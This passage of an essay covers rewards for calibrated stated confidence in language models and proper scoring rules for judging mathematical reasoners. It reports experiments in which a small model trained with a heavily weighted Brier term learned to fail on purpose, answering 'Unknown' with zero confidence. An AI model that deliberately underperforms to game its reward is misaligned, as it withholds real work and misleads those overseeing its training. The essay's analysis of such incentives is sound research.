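This gives the model a reason to choose honestly between answering and abstaining, but it doesn't produce a numerical confidence. To get one, suppose the examiner draws t at random after the model has stated a confidence c, and counts the answer only if t is below c. Suppose also that low thresholds are more likely than high ones, with density 2(1 − t). The expected reward for a correct answer is then the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to c, which is 1 − (1 − c)². For a wrong answer, it is minus the integral of 2t over the same range, which is −c². Both equal the usual reward for correctness minus the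 Brier score.

### Adding a Brier term

Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed this combined reward for training language models. Let z be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

z − (c − z)².

If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), as for any credence. The expected reward is therefore

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

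The expected score is highest when the model's stated confidence c equals p, its own probability that the answer is right. This maximum is p², which increases with p, so the model also scores best on average by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The second conclusion depends on the weight of the Brier term. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem and reports it honestly, its expected reward with a weight of k is p − kp(1 − p). Tan and colleagues show that this never decreases as p rises only if k is at most 1. At k = 2 the expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. With a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. Training on the Brier score alone is worse, because that deliberate error then earns the highest possible reward. A logarithmic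 term of weight 1 also makes deliberate errors more rewarding than honest attempts when p is below about 0.65.

Tan and colleagues found that models do learn this trick. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), on DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems. With a reward for correctness alone, the model solved 53% of the easy problems, 39% of the medium ones and 42% of the hard ones. When the reward also included a Brier term with a weight of 1, it solved 51%, 38% and 40%, and with a weight of 2, it solved less than 0.1% of each group. In some runs with rewards of this kind, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

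Models do not always learn to fail on purpose, though. On another collection, BigMath, a weight of 2 hardly changed accuracy, even on hard problems, where the model was right only 32% of the time and would have earned more by failing deliberately. Training rewards only the answers a model produces, and it may never produce a deliberate failure. A weight of at most 1 is still the safe choice, because in theory a model then gains nothing by failing on purpose, however hard the problem.

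### What the Brier term costs in practice

In theory, a Brier term of weight 1 should improve calibration without reducing accuracy. Several groups tested this in 2026 and proposed their own changes, including Wang, Luo and colleagues in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* and Lee and Lee in *RL-ARC*. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, followed by expected calibration error.

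| Study and model | Tests | Correctness only | With Brier term | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 88.0%, 0.105 | 90.2%, 0.051 | 90.2%, 0.049 |
| Same | AIME 2024 | 40.0%, 0.515 | 32.8%, 0.224 | 41.6%, 0.188 |
| Same | AIME 2025 | 28.3%, 0.593 | 24.1%, 0.134 | 28.3%, 0.130 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Average of eight | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 67.2%, 0.086 |
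| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Average of six | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Same, Qwen2.5-7B | Average of six | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | 56.5%, 0.18 |
| Same, Llama-8B | Average of six | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |

The Brier term reduced calibration error in every row, usually by about half or more. Its effect on accuracy varied. Llama-8B lost more than seven percentage points, while Qwen3-8B gained slightly in one study and lost slightly in another. The large percentage drop on AIME 2024 amounts to about two problems, since the test has only 30.

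Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to a conflict between the two aims. In an overconfident model, changes that make correct answers more likely also tend to raise its confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. They prove that the two adjustments partly oppose each other in such a model. However, their calculation includes only the effect of changing the confidence. A model that becomes more accurate while stating the same confidence also becomes less overconfident, so the conflict may be milder than the proof implies.

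The reward formula may be another cause. At a stated confidence of c, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², a difference of 2c. With a reward for correctness alone, the difference is always 1. If a model accurately states a confidence of 0.1 on a hard problem, a correct answer earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one, so the training signal for solving that problem is a fifth as strong. At 0.9 on an easy problem, the difference is 1.8, so the signal is stronger. This fits the results of Ma and colleagues, in which accuracy fell on the difficult AIME problems and rose on the easier MATH-500, though a pattern on three tests could be a coincidence.

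Their own method avoids the problem by rewarding the two parts of the output separately. The solution earns the usual 0 or 1, and the calibration reward applies only to the stated confidence. The target for that confidence combines the success rate over eight attempts at the problem with the result of the attempt being scored.

The penalty is the absolute distance from this target, and Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper score. For a problem the model solves 70% of the time, an equal mix gives a target of 0.85 after a success and 0.35 after a failure. If the model can't tell which attempts succeeded, it minimizes the expected distance by always saying 0.85. The method's good results therefore come from separating the rewards and averaging over attempts, and perhaps in spite of the penalty.

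Lee and Lee ask the model for a second number, its confidence in the reasoning behind the answer. They penalize a correct answer if the two numbers differ, and a wrong answer if confidence in the reasoning was high. This recovers most of the lost accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B and more than half for Llama-8B. The extra penalties also make slight underconfidence optimal. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right gets the best expected score by stating about 0.58. Most models are so overconfident that this helps, but it would eventually make them underconfident.

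### Confidence that collapses to a few values

A model can have a low calibration error even if it assigns nearly the same confidence to every problem. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from each of three small models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for correct ones.

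Training Qwen3-8B with the Brier term reduced its calibration error, but the model did not get better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It mostly changed how often it reported each of a few common confidence values, until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

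This happens because a model learns only from the confidences it actually states during training. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards or away from a value is proportional to how often the model already uses it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on a type of problem, and it says 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.3 in the remaining 1%. Although 0.3 has a much better expected Brier score, the push towards it is about 25 times weaker than if the model used both values equally often.

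They address this by adding a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers per question and replace each stated confidence with a mix of the success rate on that question and the correctness of that answer. They choose training examples so that every confidence level appears equally often, and train the model on the reasoning only when the answer is correct. This reduced the calibration error on the eight mathematics tests from 0.145 to 0.086, and the model became better at separating correct from wrong answers.

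*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the trouble starts with making the model write its confidence as text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or digit, and most of this information is lost when it picks one. Fan and colleagues took a model trained only for correctness and replaced the number it wrote with the average over the digits it might have written. On mathematics, this raised the chance that a correct answer ranks above a wrong one from about 78% to 86%, with no further training. The calibration error hardly changed, so the model had the information to rank its answers better, but its confidence in them was still too high overall.

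Their own method reserves two special words in the model's vocabulary and calculates confidence from the relative probability of the two words. Because this quantity varies smoothly, training can adjust it directly, without the model first having to generate a better number. On mathematics, the method produced 372 usable confidence thresholds, compared with 15 for a model trained with the Brier term. Among the half of the answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were correct, compared with 95.2% for the Brier-trained model.

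The earlier *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also trains on the probabilities of all the numbers that a model might state, by averaging their Brier scores. The models learned from general-knowledge questions, so testing them on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K showed whether their calibration carried over. Calibration error fell from 0.19 to 0.13 for a Llama model and from 0.29 to 0.21 for a Mistral model, but stayed at 0.13 for a Qwen model.

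All these experiments used models with at most about eight billion parameters, which are far weaker than the systems that settled famous conjectures in 2026. They show that a reward can make stated confidence more honest, but not how well calibrated the strongest models are. The one study that tested a much stronger model on open conjectures found extreme overconfidence.

### Statements the model cannot settle

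Few tests measure a model's credence in a statement it can neither prove nor refute. The training methods above need problems with known answers, and they reward confidence in the answer the model has just given. In the 100-conjecture study, the question was about the chance of success, and Jenne and colleagues asked only for a verdict. Claude's answer about the Riemann hypothesis was a forecast of a proof, not a credence in the hypothesis.

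Calibration on test problems may not carry over to open conjectures. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the model trained with the Brier term had a calibration error of 0.145 on mathematics but 0.312 on general reasoning, which it had not trained on. Competition problems, unlike open conjectures, have short solutions that somebody already knows, so a model can learn from them that a solution that looks nearly complete usually is.

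Developers could train and test the missing kind of credence on statements that a larger computation can settle, which avoids the selection problem. For instance, a model could have ten seconds to estimate the probability that a given integer has an even number of prime factors. As with human forecasters, a good record on such statements might not carry over to conjectures about infinitely many cases.

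Another useful test would be to elicit a model's credence before and after a failed attempt. For example, a model might give a conjecture 0.8 and believe that it would find a proof with probability 0.6 if the conjecture is true, and a counterexample with probability 0.2 if it is false. If it finds neither, its credence should fall to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.16), or about 0.67. But if its real chances were only 0.1 and 0.03, the failure is weak evidence and the credence should stay at about 0.79. A model as overconfident about its abilities as the one in the 100-conjecture study could therefore also draw the wrong conclusions about mathematics, by treating its failure to find a proof as a sign that none exists.

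## Which scores reward a useful reasoner

A reasoner is useful if people who act on its credences make better decisions. These decisions might include whether to rely on an unproved lemma, whether to trust the assumption behind a cipher, which problem to attempt, or whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

Each such decision has a threshold credence above which relying on the statement is worthwhile. The lemma in the earlier example saves ten days if it is true and wastes twenty if it is false. At credence p, relying on it gains 10p − 20(1 − p) days on average, which is positive when p is above 2/3. If an engineer would lose 999 times as much from a broken cipher as a safer cipher would cost, the engineer should rely on the assumption behind the cipher only at credences above 0.999.

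The choice between seeking a proof and seeking a counterexample depends on how hard each is to find. Suppose a year's work has a 10% chance of producing a proof if a conjecture is true, and a 60% chance of producing a counterexample if it is false. If both results are equally valuable, seeking a proof is the better choice only when the probability that the conjecture is true exceeds 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. A mathematician who is 80% sure should therefore look for a counterexample. The choice between problems depends on the chance of settling each one, so a problem worth ten times as much as another is the better choice only if the chance of settling it is more than a tenth as large.

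### Proper scores as averages over decisions

A single decision depends only on which side of the threshold the credence falls. The person with the lemma does the same thing at 0.7 as at 0.95. But someone who publishes a credence rarely knows who will use it, so a general score has to average over many thresholds.

Let c be the threshold, and scale the losses so that the two possible mistakes cost 1 in total. Relying on a false statement then costs c, and failing to rely on a true one costs 1 − c. For the lemma, these are 20/30 and 10/30. Let m(c) be the weight that the scorer gives to decisions with threshold c. A credence of q in a true statement leads to a mistake at every threshold above q, and a credence of q in a false statement leads to one at every threshold below q. The penalties are therefore

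S(q, 1) = the integral of (1 − c)·m(c) from q to 1,

S(q, 0) = the integral of c·m(c) from 0 to q.

Schervish (1989) showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* that essentially every proper score has this form for some choice of weights. Such a score rewards honesty because someone with credence p who reports q causes choices they consider wrong at the thresholds between p and q, and does not affect the choices at other thresholds.

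Equal weights m(c) = 2 give the Brier score, with penalties of (1 − q)² for a true statement and q² for a false one. The weights m(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), which are largest near 0 and 1, give the logarithmic score. For a true statement, the factor 1 − c cancels and the penalty is the integral of 1/c from q to 1, which is −ln q. For a false statement, c cancels and the penalty is the integral of 1/(1 − c) from 0 to q, which is −ln(1 − q).

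In *Proper Scoring Rules*, Shalizi asks for the best reasons to use any proper score other than the logarithmic one. Levinstein (2017) uses Schervish's theorem in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* to give an answer, that the right score depends on the decisions a person expects to face.

### Users who need near-certainty

The engineer cares mostly about thresholds close to 1. The logarithmic score gives slightly more total weight to thresholds between 0.99 and 0.999 than to those between 0.5 and 0.9. The Brier score gives the first range only about 2% as much weight as the second.

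Suppose 9,999 out of every 10,000 assumptions of some kind are true. One reasoner gives each of them 0.9999 and another gives each 0.99, which is too low for the engineer to use any of them. Over 100 assumptions, the second reasoner's total Brier score is worse by only 0.01 on average, which is the expected loss from saying 0.6 instead of 0.5 on a single statement. Under the logarithmic score, the average difference is 0.95, or about 46 times the expected loss from that single error.

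The logarithmic score therefore suits the engineer better, though it is too sensitive to extreme probabilities. In Levinstein's example, a 1% chance of a house fire and a 0.01% chance call for different insurance, but one in a million and one in ten million lead to the same behavior. The logarithmic score still distinguishes these last two, and its infinite penalty for certainty in a falsehood exceeds any actual damage.

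One remedy is to average only over thresholds that somebody might use. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for both scores, in response to a complaint from medicine that the Brier score includes thresholds no doctor would consider. If the engineer keeps the logarithmic weights only between 0.99 and 0.9999, the penalty for certainty in a false assumption is ln 100, or about 4.6. But the score is then no longer strictly proper. A reasoner with a credence of 0.8 gets the same expected score by reporting 0.3, because both are below every threshold that counts.

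### Calibration without knowledge

Consider 100 lemmas, of which 80 are true. A constant reasoner gives 0.8 to all of them. A pattern learner gives 0.99 to 72 lemmas, of which 70 are true, and 0.3 to the other 28, of which 10 are true. The constant reasoner is perfectly calibrated. The pattern learner is slightly off, since the frequencies in its two groups are 0.972 and 0.357. Yet the constant reasoner has a mean Brier score of 0.16, and the pattern learner's is

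(70 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.99² + 10 × 0.7² + 18 × 0.3²)/100 ≈ 0.085.

If relying on a lemma saves ten days when it is true and wastes twenty when it is false, someone who trusts the constant reasoner relies on all 100 and saves a net 80 × 10 − 20 × 20 = 400 days. Someone who trusts the pattern learner relies on 72 and saves a net 70 × 10 − 2 × 20 = 660 days.

The pattern learner is the better guide at every threshold between 0.357 and 0.972. The constant reasoner is better only between 0.3 and 0.357 and between 0.972 and 0.99, where the pattern learner's small errors lead to wrong choices. At the remaining thresholds, the two reasoners lead to the same choices. A cautious engineer with a threshold of 0.98 would be right to prefer the constant reasoner, because its credences would at least keep the engineer from relying on two false lemmas.

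Small calibration errors of this kind are easy to repair. Foster and Hart (2022) prove in *Calibeating* that replacing each forecast with the frequency observed when the forecaster previously gave the same probability removes the penalty for miscalibration in the long run. Correcting the pattern learner's two credences perfectly would lower its score only from 0.085 to 0.084. The procedure can't help the constant reasoner, which gives every lemma the same probability. Foster and Hart conclude that one should test experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

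A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing the base rate. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomize can make stated probabilities match observed frequencies arbitrarily closely on any sequence of events.

One simple method allows only the credences 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each credence, the forecaster keeps a tally of the number of true statements so far minus the number expected. The tally at 0 is never negative and the tally at 1 is never positive, so there must be two neighboring credences where the lower has a tally of at least zero and the higher has a tally of at most zero. The forecaster chooses between these two at random, with probabilities that balance the tallies.

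Suppose the tally is +3 at 0.4 and −1 at 0.5. The forecaster says 0.4 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4. If the next statement is true, the larger error has a 1/4 chance of growing and the smaller error has a 3/4 chance of shrinking, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the statement is false, both effects reverse and again nearly cancel. The tallies therefore stay small compared with the number of statements, apart from an error due to the spacing of the credences, which a finer grid reduces.

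This forecaster doesn't use the content of the statements. It only needs to learn afterwards whether each was true, so the method is useless for conjectures that stay open but works well for statements that a computer can settle. The forecaster has to randomize, because a program that doesn't can be off by at least 1/2 every time. This happens if each statement asserts that the program will give that very statement a credence below 1/2, since the statement is then true exactly when the credence is below 1/2.

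### Calibration measures based on decisions

Passing a calibration test is thus not evidence of mathematical knowledge, but calibration still protects people who act on the credences. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that a forecaster who is calibrated by the usual squared measure is also calibrated under every bounded proper score, which excludes the logarithmic score. They also show that the calibration error under the score generated by a decision equals the user's regret, which is how much the user lost by trusting the credences instead of the observed frequencies.

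*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that forecasts optimized for one score, such as the Brier score, can still leave some users with high regret. Its measure is the largest amount, under any bounded proper score, by which the forecaster does worse than someone who always states the base rate. A low value guarantees that no user would have done much better by using the base rate.

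A low U-calibration error is a useful guarantee, but the measure is a poor way to rank reasoners. The constant reasoner states the base rate, so its error is zero. The pattern learner's error is positive, because a user with a threshold just above 0.3 would have done better with the base rate. The measure ranks the constant reasoner higher, although most users would save far more with the pattern learner.

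In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) use a stricter measure, which is how much a user could have gained by consistently swapping one action for another, such as rejecting every lemma that the user accepted. It is zero only for a calibrated reasoner, but nobody can estimate it reliably from a finite record. If a mathematician gives 200 conjectures 200 slightly different credences, each response can be swapped for the ideal one in hindsight. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that a perfectly calibrated forecaster with credences spread between 1/3 and 2/3 can appear to cause a loss of at least 1/9 per statement, however long the record. They propose that users act on suitably rounded credences, so that each one occurs often enough to test.

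Calibration measures can also reward dishonesty. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that, on all previously known calibration measures, a reasoner never does worse by replacing every credence with the average of them all. The pattern learner's credences average 0.797. Reporting that number for all 100 lemmas would cut its expected calibration error from 0.029 to 0.003 but worsen its Brier score from 0.085 to 0.16.

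Their own measure splits the statements at a random boundary between 0 and 1, according to whether their credences fall below or above it. In each part, it squares the difference between the sum of the credences and the number of true statements. It adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of statements, and averages over all boundaries. Reporting honest credences gives the lowest expected error, but a reasoner who has seen the whole list can expect the same error from reporting its average credence for every statement. The measure therefore removes the incentive to conceal individual credences but gives no incentive to disclose them. The tie disappears if the reasoner must fix its method before the scorer draws the statements.

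Honesty is harder to ensure when the answers arrive one at a time. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that also applies to mathematics. A reasoner faces 100 statements that it can only guess at, then 100 that it knows to be false and 100 that it knows to be true. It assigns 0.5 to each of the first 100 and learns that 55 are true. If it answers the rest honestly, its calibration error is 5/300, or 0.017. If it instead assigns 0.5 to ten of the statements that it knows to be false, 55 of the 110 statements at that credence are true, and its error is zero.

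*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure can rule out all such tricks if it also separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in the long run. The paper comes very close to ruling them out by subtracting an allowance for luck and adding a small multiple of the Brier score. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) finds a similar conflict between rewarding honesty and giving every user guarantees, but the conflict mostly disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise. The Brier score is truthful and rewards knowledge, so it makes sense to reward reasoners with a proper score and use calibration measures to diagnose their errors.

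### When more thought is worth its price

None of these scores takes into account how long a reasoner takes. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, make the payoff of a decision depend on the computation it requires. In one of their examples, a person without a computer wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. They expect many people to pass on all but simple numbers.

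Someone with a good credence can do better by answering than by passing. About 6.3% of the numbers near 7.6 million are prime, so answering "not prime" for a random one earns $874 on average without any calculation. Passing is best only for someone whose credence that the number is prime is between 0.4995 and 0.5005. However, a person offered this bet might reasonably suspect that somebody had picked a hard number instead of a random one.

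The time worth spending on an attempt to prove a lemma depends on one's credence that the lemma is true and one's credence that the attempt will settle it. With the same gains and losses, knowing whether the lemma is true is worth 6 days at a credence of 0.6, 4 days at 0.8, and 1 day at 0.95. If an attempt has a 30% chance of settling the lemma and a failure would leave the credence unchanged, the attempt is worth 0.3 times these figures. At a credence of 0.6, it is therefore worth making if it takes less than 1.8 days.

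Overconfidence about the attempt wastes time even if the credence in the lemma is sound. The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested on conjectures in geometric analysis assigned an average probability of 62% to settling a conjecture, but it settled only 10% of them. At a credence of 0.6, a reasoner with the same bias would spend up to 3.7 days on an attempt worth 0.6 days.

The choice of score also affects which kind of work looks best. Levinstein compares two ways of learning about a ball game, and the same numbers apply to a conjecture with a credence of 0.5. Partial evidence would move the credence to 0.75 or 0.25. A proof attempt would have a 20% chance of settling the conjecture, whether it is true or false, and would otherwise teach nothing. Lower scores are better, so the partial evidence is better under the Brier score, with an expected score of 0.1875 against 0.2 for the attempt.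 The attempt is better under the logarithmic score, with an expected score of about 0.55 against 0.56 for the evidence. Someone who needs near-certainty has more reason to try for a proof.

Adding a penalty for computation to the Brier score allows a fast guesser to be compared with a slow prover. The table shows the resulting scores for the methods of judging whether a number near 7.6 million is prime, with different penalties per division.

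| Method | Average divisions | Charge 0.0001 | Charge 0.001 | Charge 0.002 | Charge 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the density of primes | 0 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.059 | **0.059** |
| Divide by the primes below 100 | 5.3 | 0.031 | 0.035 | **0.041** | 0.083 |
| Divide by the primes below 1,000 | 19 | 0.015 | **0.032** | 0.051 | 0.203 |
| Divide by every prime up to the square root | 35 | **0.004** | 0.035 | 0.070 | 0.350 |

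Each method is best at one of the four charges. Schervish's result helps to set the charge, because with equally weighted thresholds a user's average loss is half the Brier score times the total stake. If the two mistakes together cost $100, the guesser who uses only the density loses an average of $2.95 per number. The complete method is then better than guessing if a division costs less than about 8 cents. MacFie fixes a budget instead of setting a charge, but then a method that uses a hundredth of the budget gets no credit for the saving.

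### Four reasoners under five views

We can compare the constant reasoner and the pattern learner with two more reasoners on the same 100 lemmas. The first is an overconfident prover that claims to have proved or refuted every lemma. It assigns probability 0.99 to 75 lemmas, of which 70 are true, and 0.01 to the other 25, of which 10 are true. The second answers only easy questions. It assigns 0.99 to 24 true lemmas and 0.01 to 6 false ones, and leaves the other 70 blank, of which 56 are true.

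| Reasoner | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0 | 400 |
| Pattern learner | 0.085 | 0.28 | 0.029 | 660 |
| Overconfident prover | 0.147 | 0.70 | 0.140 | 600 |
| Easy questions only, blanks ignored | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 240 |
| Same, blanks counted as 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.49 | 0.213 | 240 |
| Same, blanks counted as 0.8 | 0.112 | 0.35 | 0.003 | 520 |

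The overconfident prover beats the constant reasoner on the Brier score and saves 200 more days. On the logarithmic score, it does slightly worse than someone who always says 0.5. Each result is appropriate for a different user, since the prover's answers help a person with a threshold of 2/3 but would badly mislead the engineer.

The next table shows how these reasoners fare under each of the five views. Its third row gives the winnings of a trader who buys or sells one $1 share in each lemma at the reasoner's price. We assume the trader knows the pattern learner's two groups when trading against the constant reasoner.

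| View | Constant | Pattern learner | Overconfident prover | Easy questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the settled statements | Mediocre | Good | Mediocre or bad, depending on the score | Nearly perfect if blanks don't count |
| Coherence with what the reasoner has noticed | Passes | Passes | Passes until it notices a mistake | Passes |
| No efficient trader profits | Loses $24.80 | Loses $2.88 | Loses $14.00 | Fails, as 70 lemmas have no price |
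| Average accuracy within a budget | Best if the budget is tiny | Best if the budget covers finding the pattern | Pays for its errors, and may exceed the budget | Has to answer everything |
| Respect for known arguments | Fails if a known argument separates the lemmas | Passes if an argument supports the pattern | Fails, because it ignores gaps in its proofs | Passes on 30, gives no estimate for 70 |

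Scoring only settled statements rewards accuracy, but people can raise their scores by choosing easy questions. The list of statements can be fixed in advance to prevent this, but then the scorer has to assign a probability to each statement left unanswered. The base rate is a better choice than 0.5, because someone who gets no answer can still act on the base rate. A reasoner that answers only easy questions then gets credit only for the 30 lemmas it settled. A reporter can still gain by stating the probability that a statement is true given that it gets settled, rather than the probability that it is true.

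Reasoners can easily satisfy coherence without gaming it. Its defenders can present it as a minimum requirement rather than a way to rank reasoners. Pettigrew's demand that people make every check that is worth the effort would also count against the constant reasoner if a quick look at the lemmas was likely to reveal the pattern.

The betting criterion rewards a reasoner for finding every pattern that an efficient trader could use, but it sets no deadline. Running a fixed set of traders for a limited time, as in the table, would set one. A reasoner who knows which traders are in the set could then look only for the patterns they use, so the scorer should keep some of the traders secret.

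Average accuracy is too sensitive to the choice of statements. Adding 900 trivial lemmas that everyone gets right would shrink the gap between the constant reasoner and the pattern learner from 0.075 to 0.0075. A scorer can fix the collection in advance, and can also weight each statement by the decisions that depend on it. Levinstein suggests such weighting for credences in general, since people are much more likely to bet on rain than on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. By the same reasoning, a lemma that supports fifty later theorems should count for more than one that nobody will use.

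Of the five methods, only checking credences against known arguments can penalize the overconfident prover for a gap before anyone settles the lemma or bets on it. Someone can game this method by supplying a one-sided selection of true arguments. It may also reject a pattern learner that predicts well but can't explain why. Defenders can reply that an unexplained pattern may fail without warning, as one of Zhi-Wei Sun's conjectures did at 51,156. That is a good reason to keep looking for an explanation, but a mathematician who has to choose lemmas today would still save more days by trusting the pattern learner than any other reasoner.
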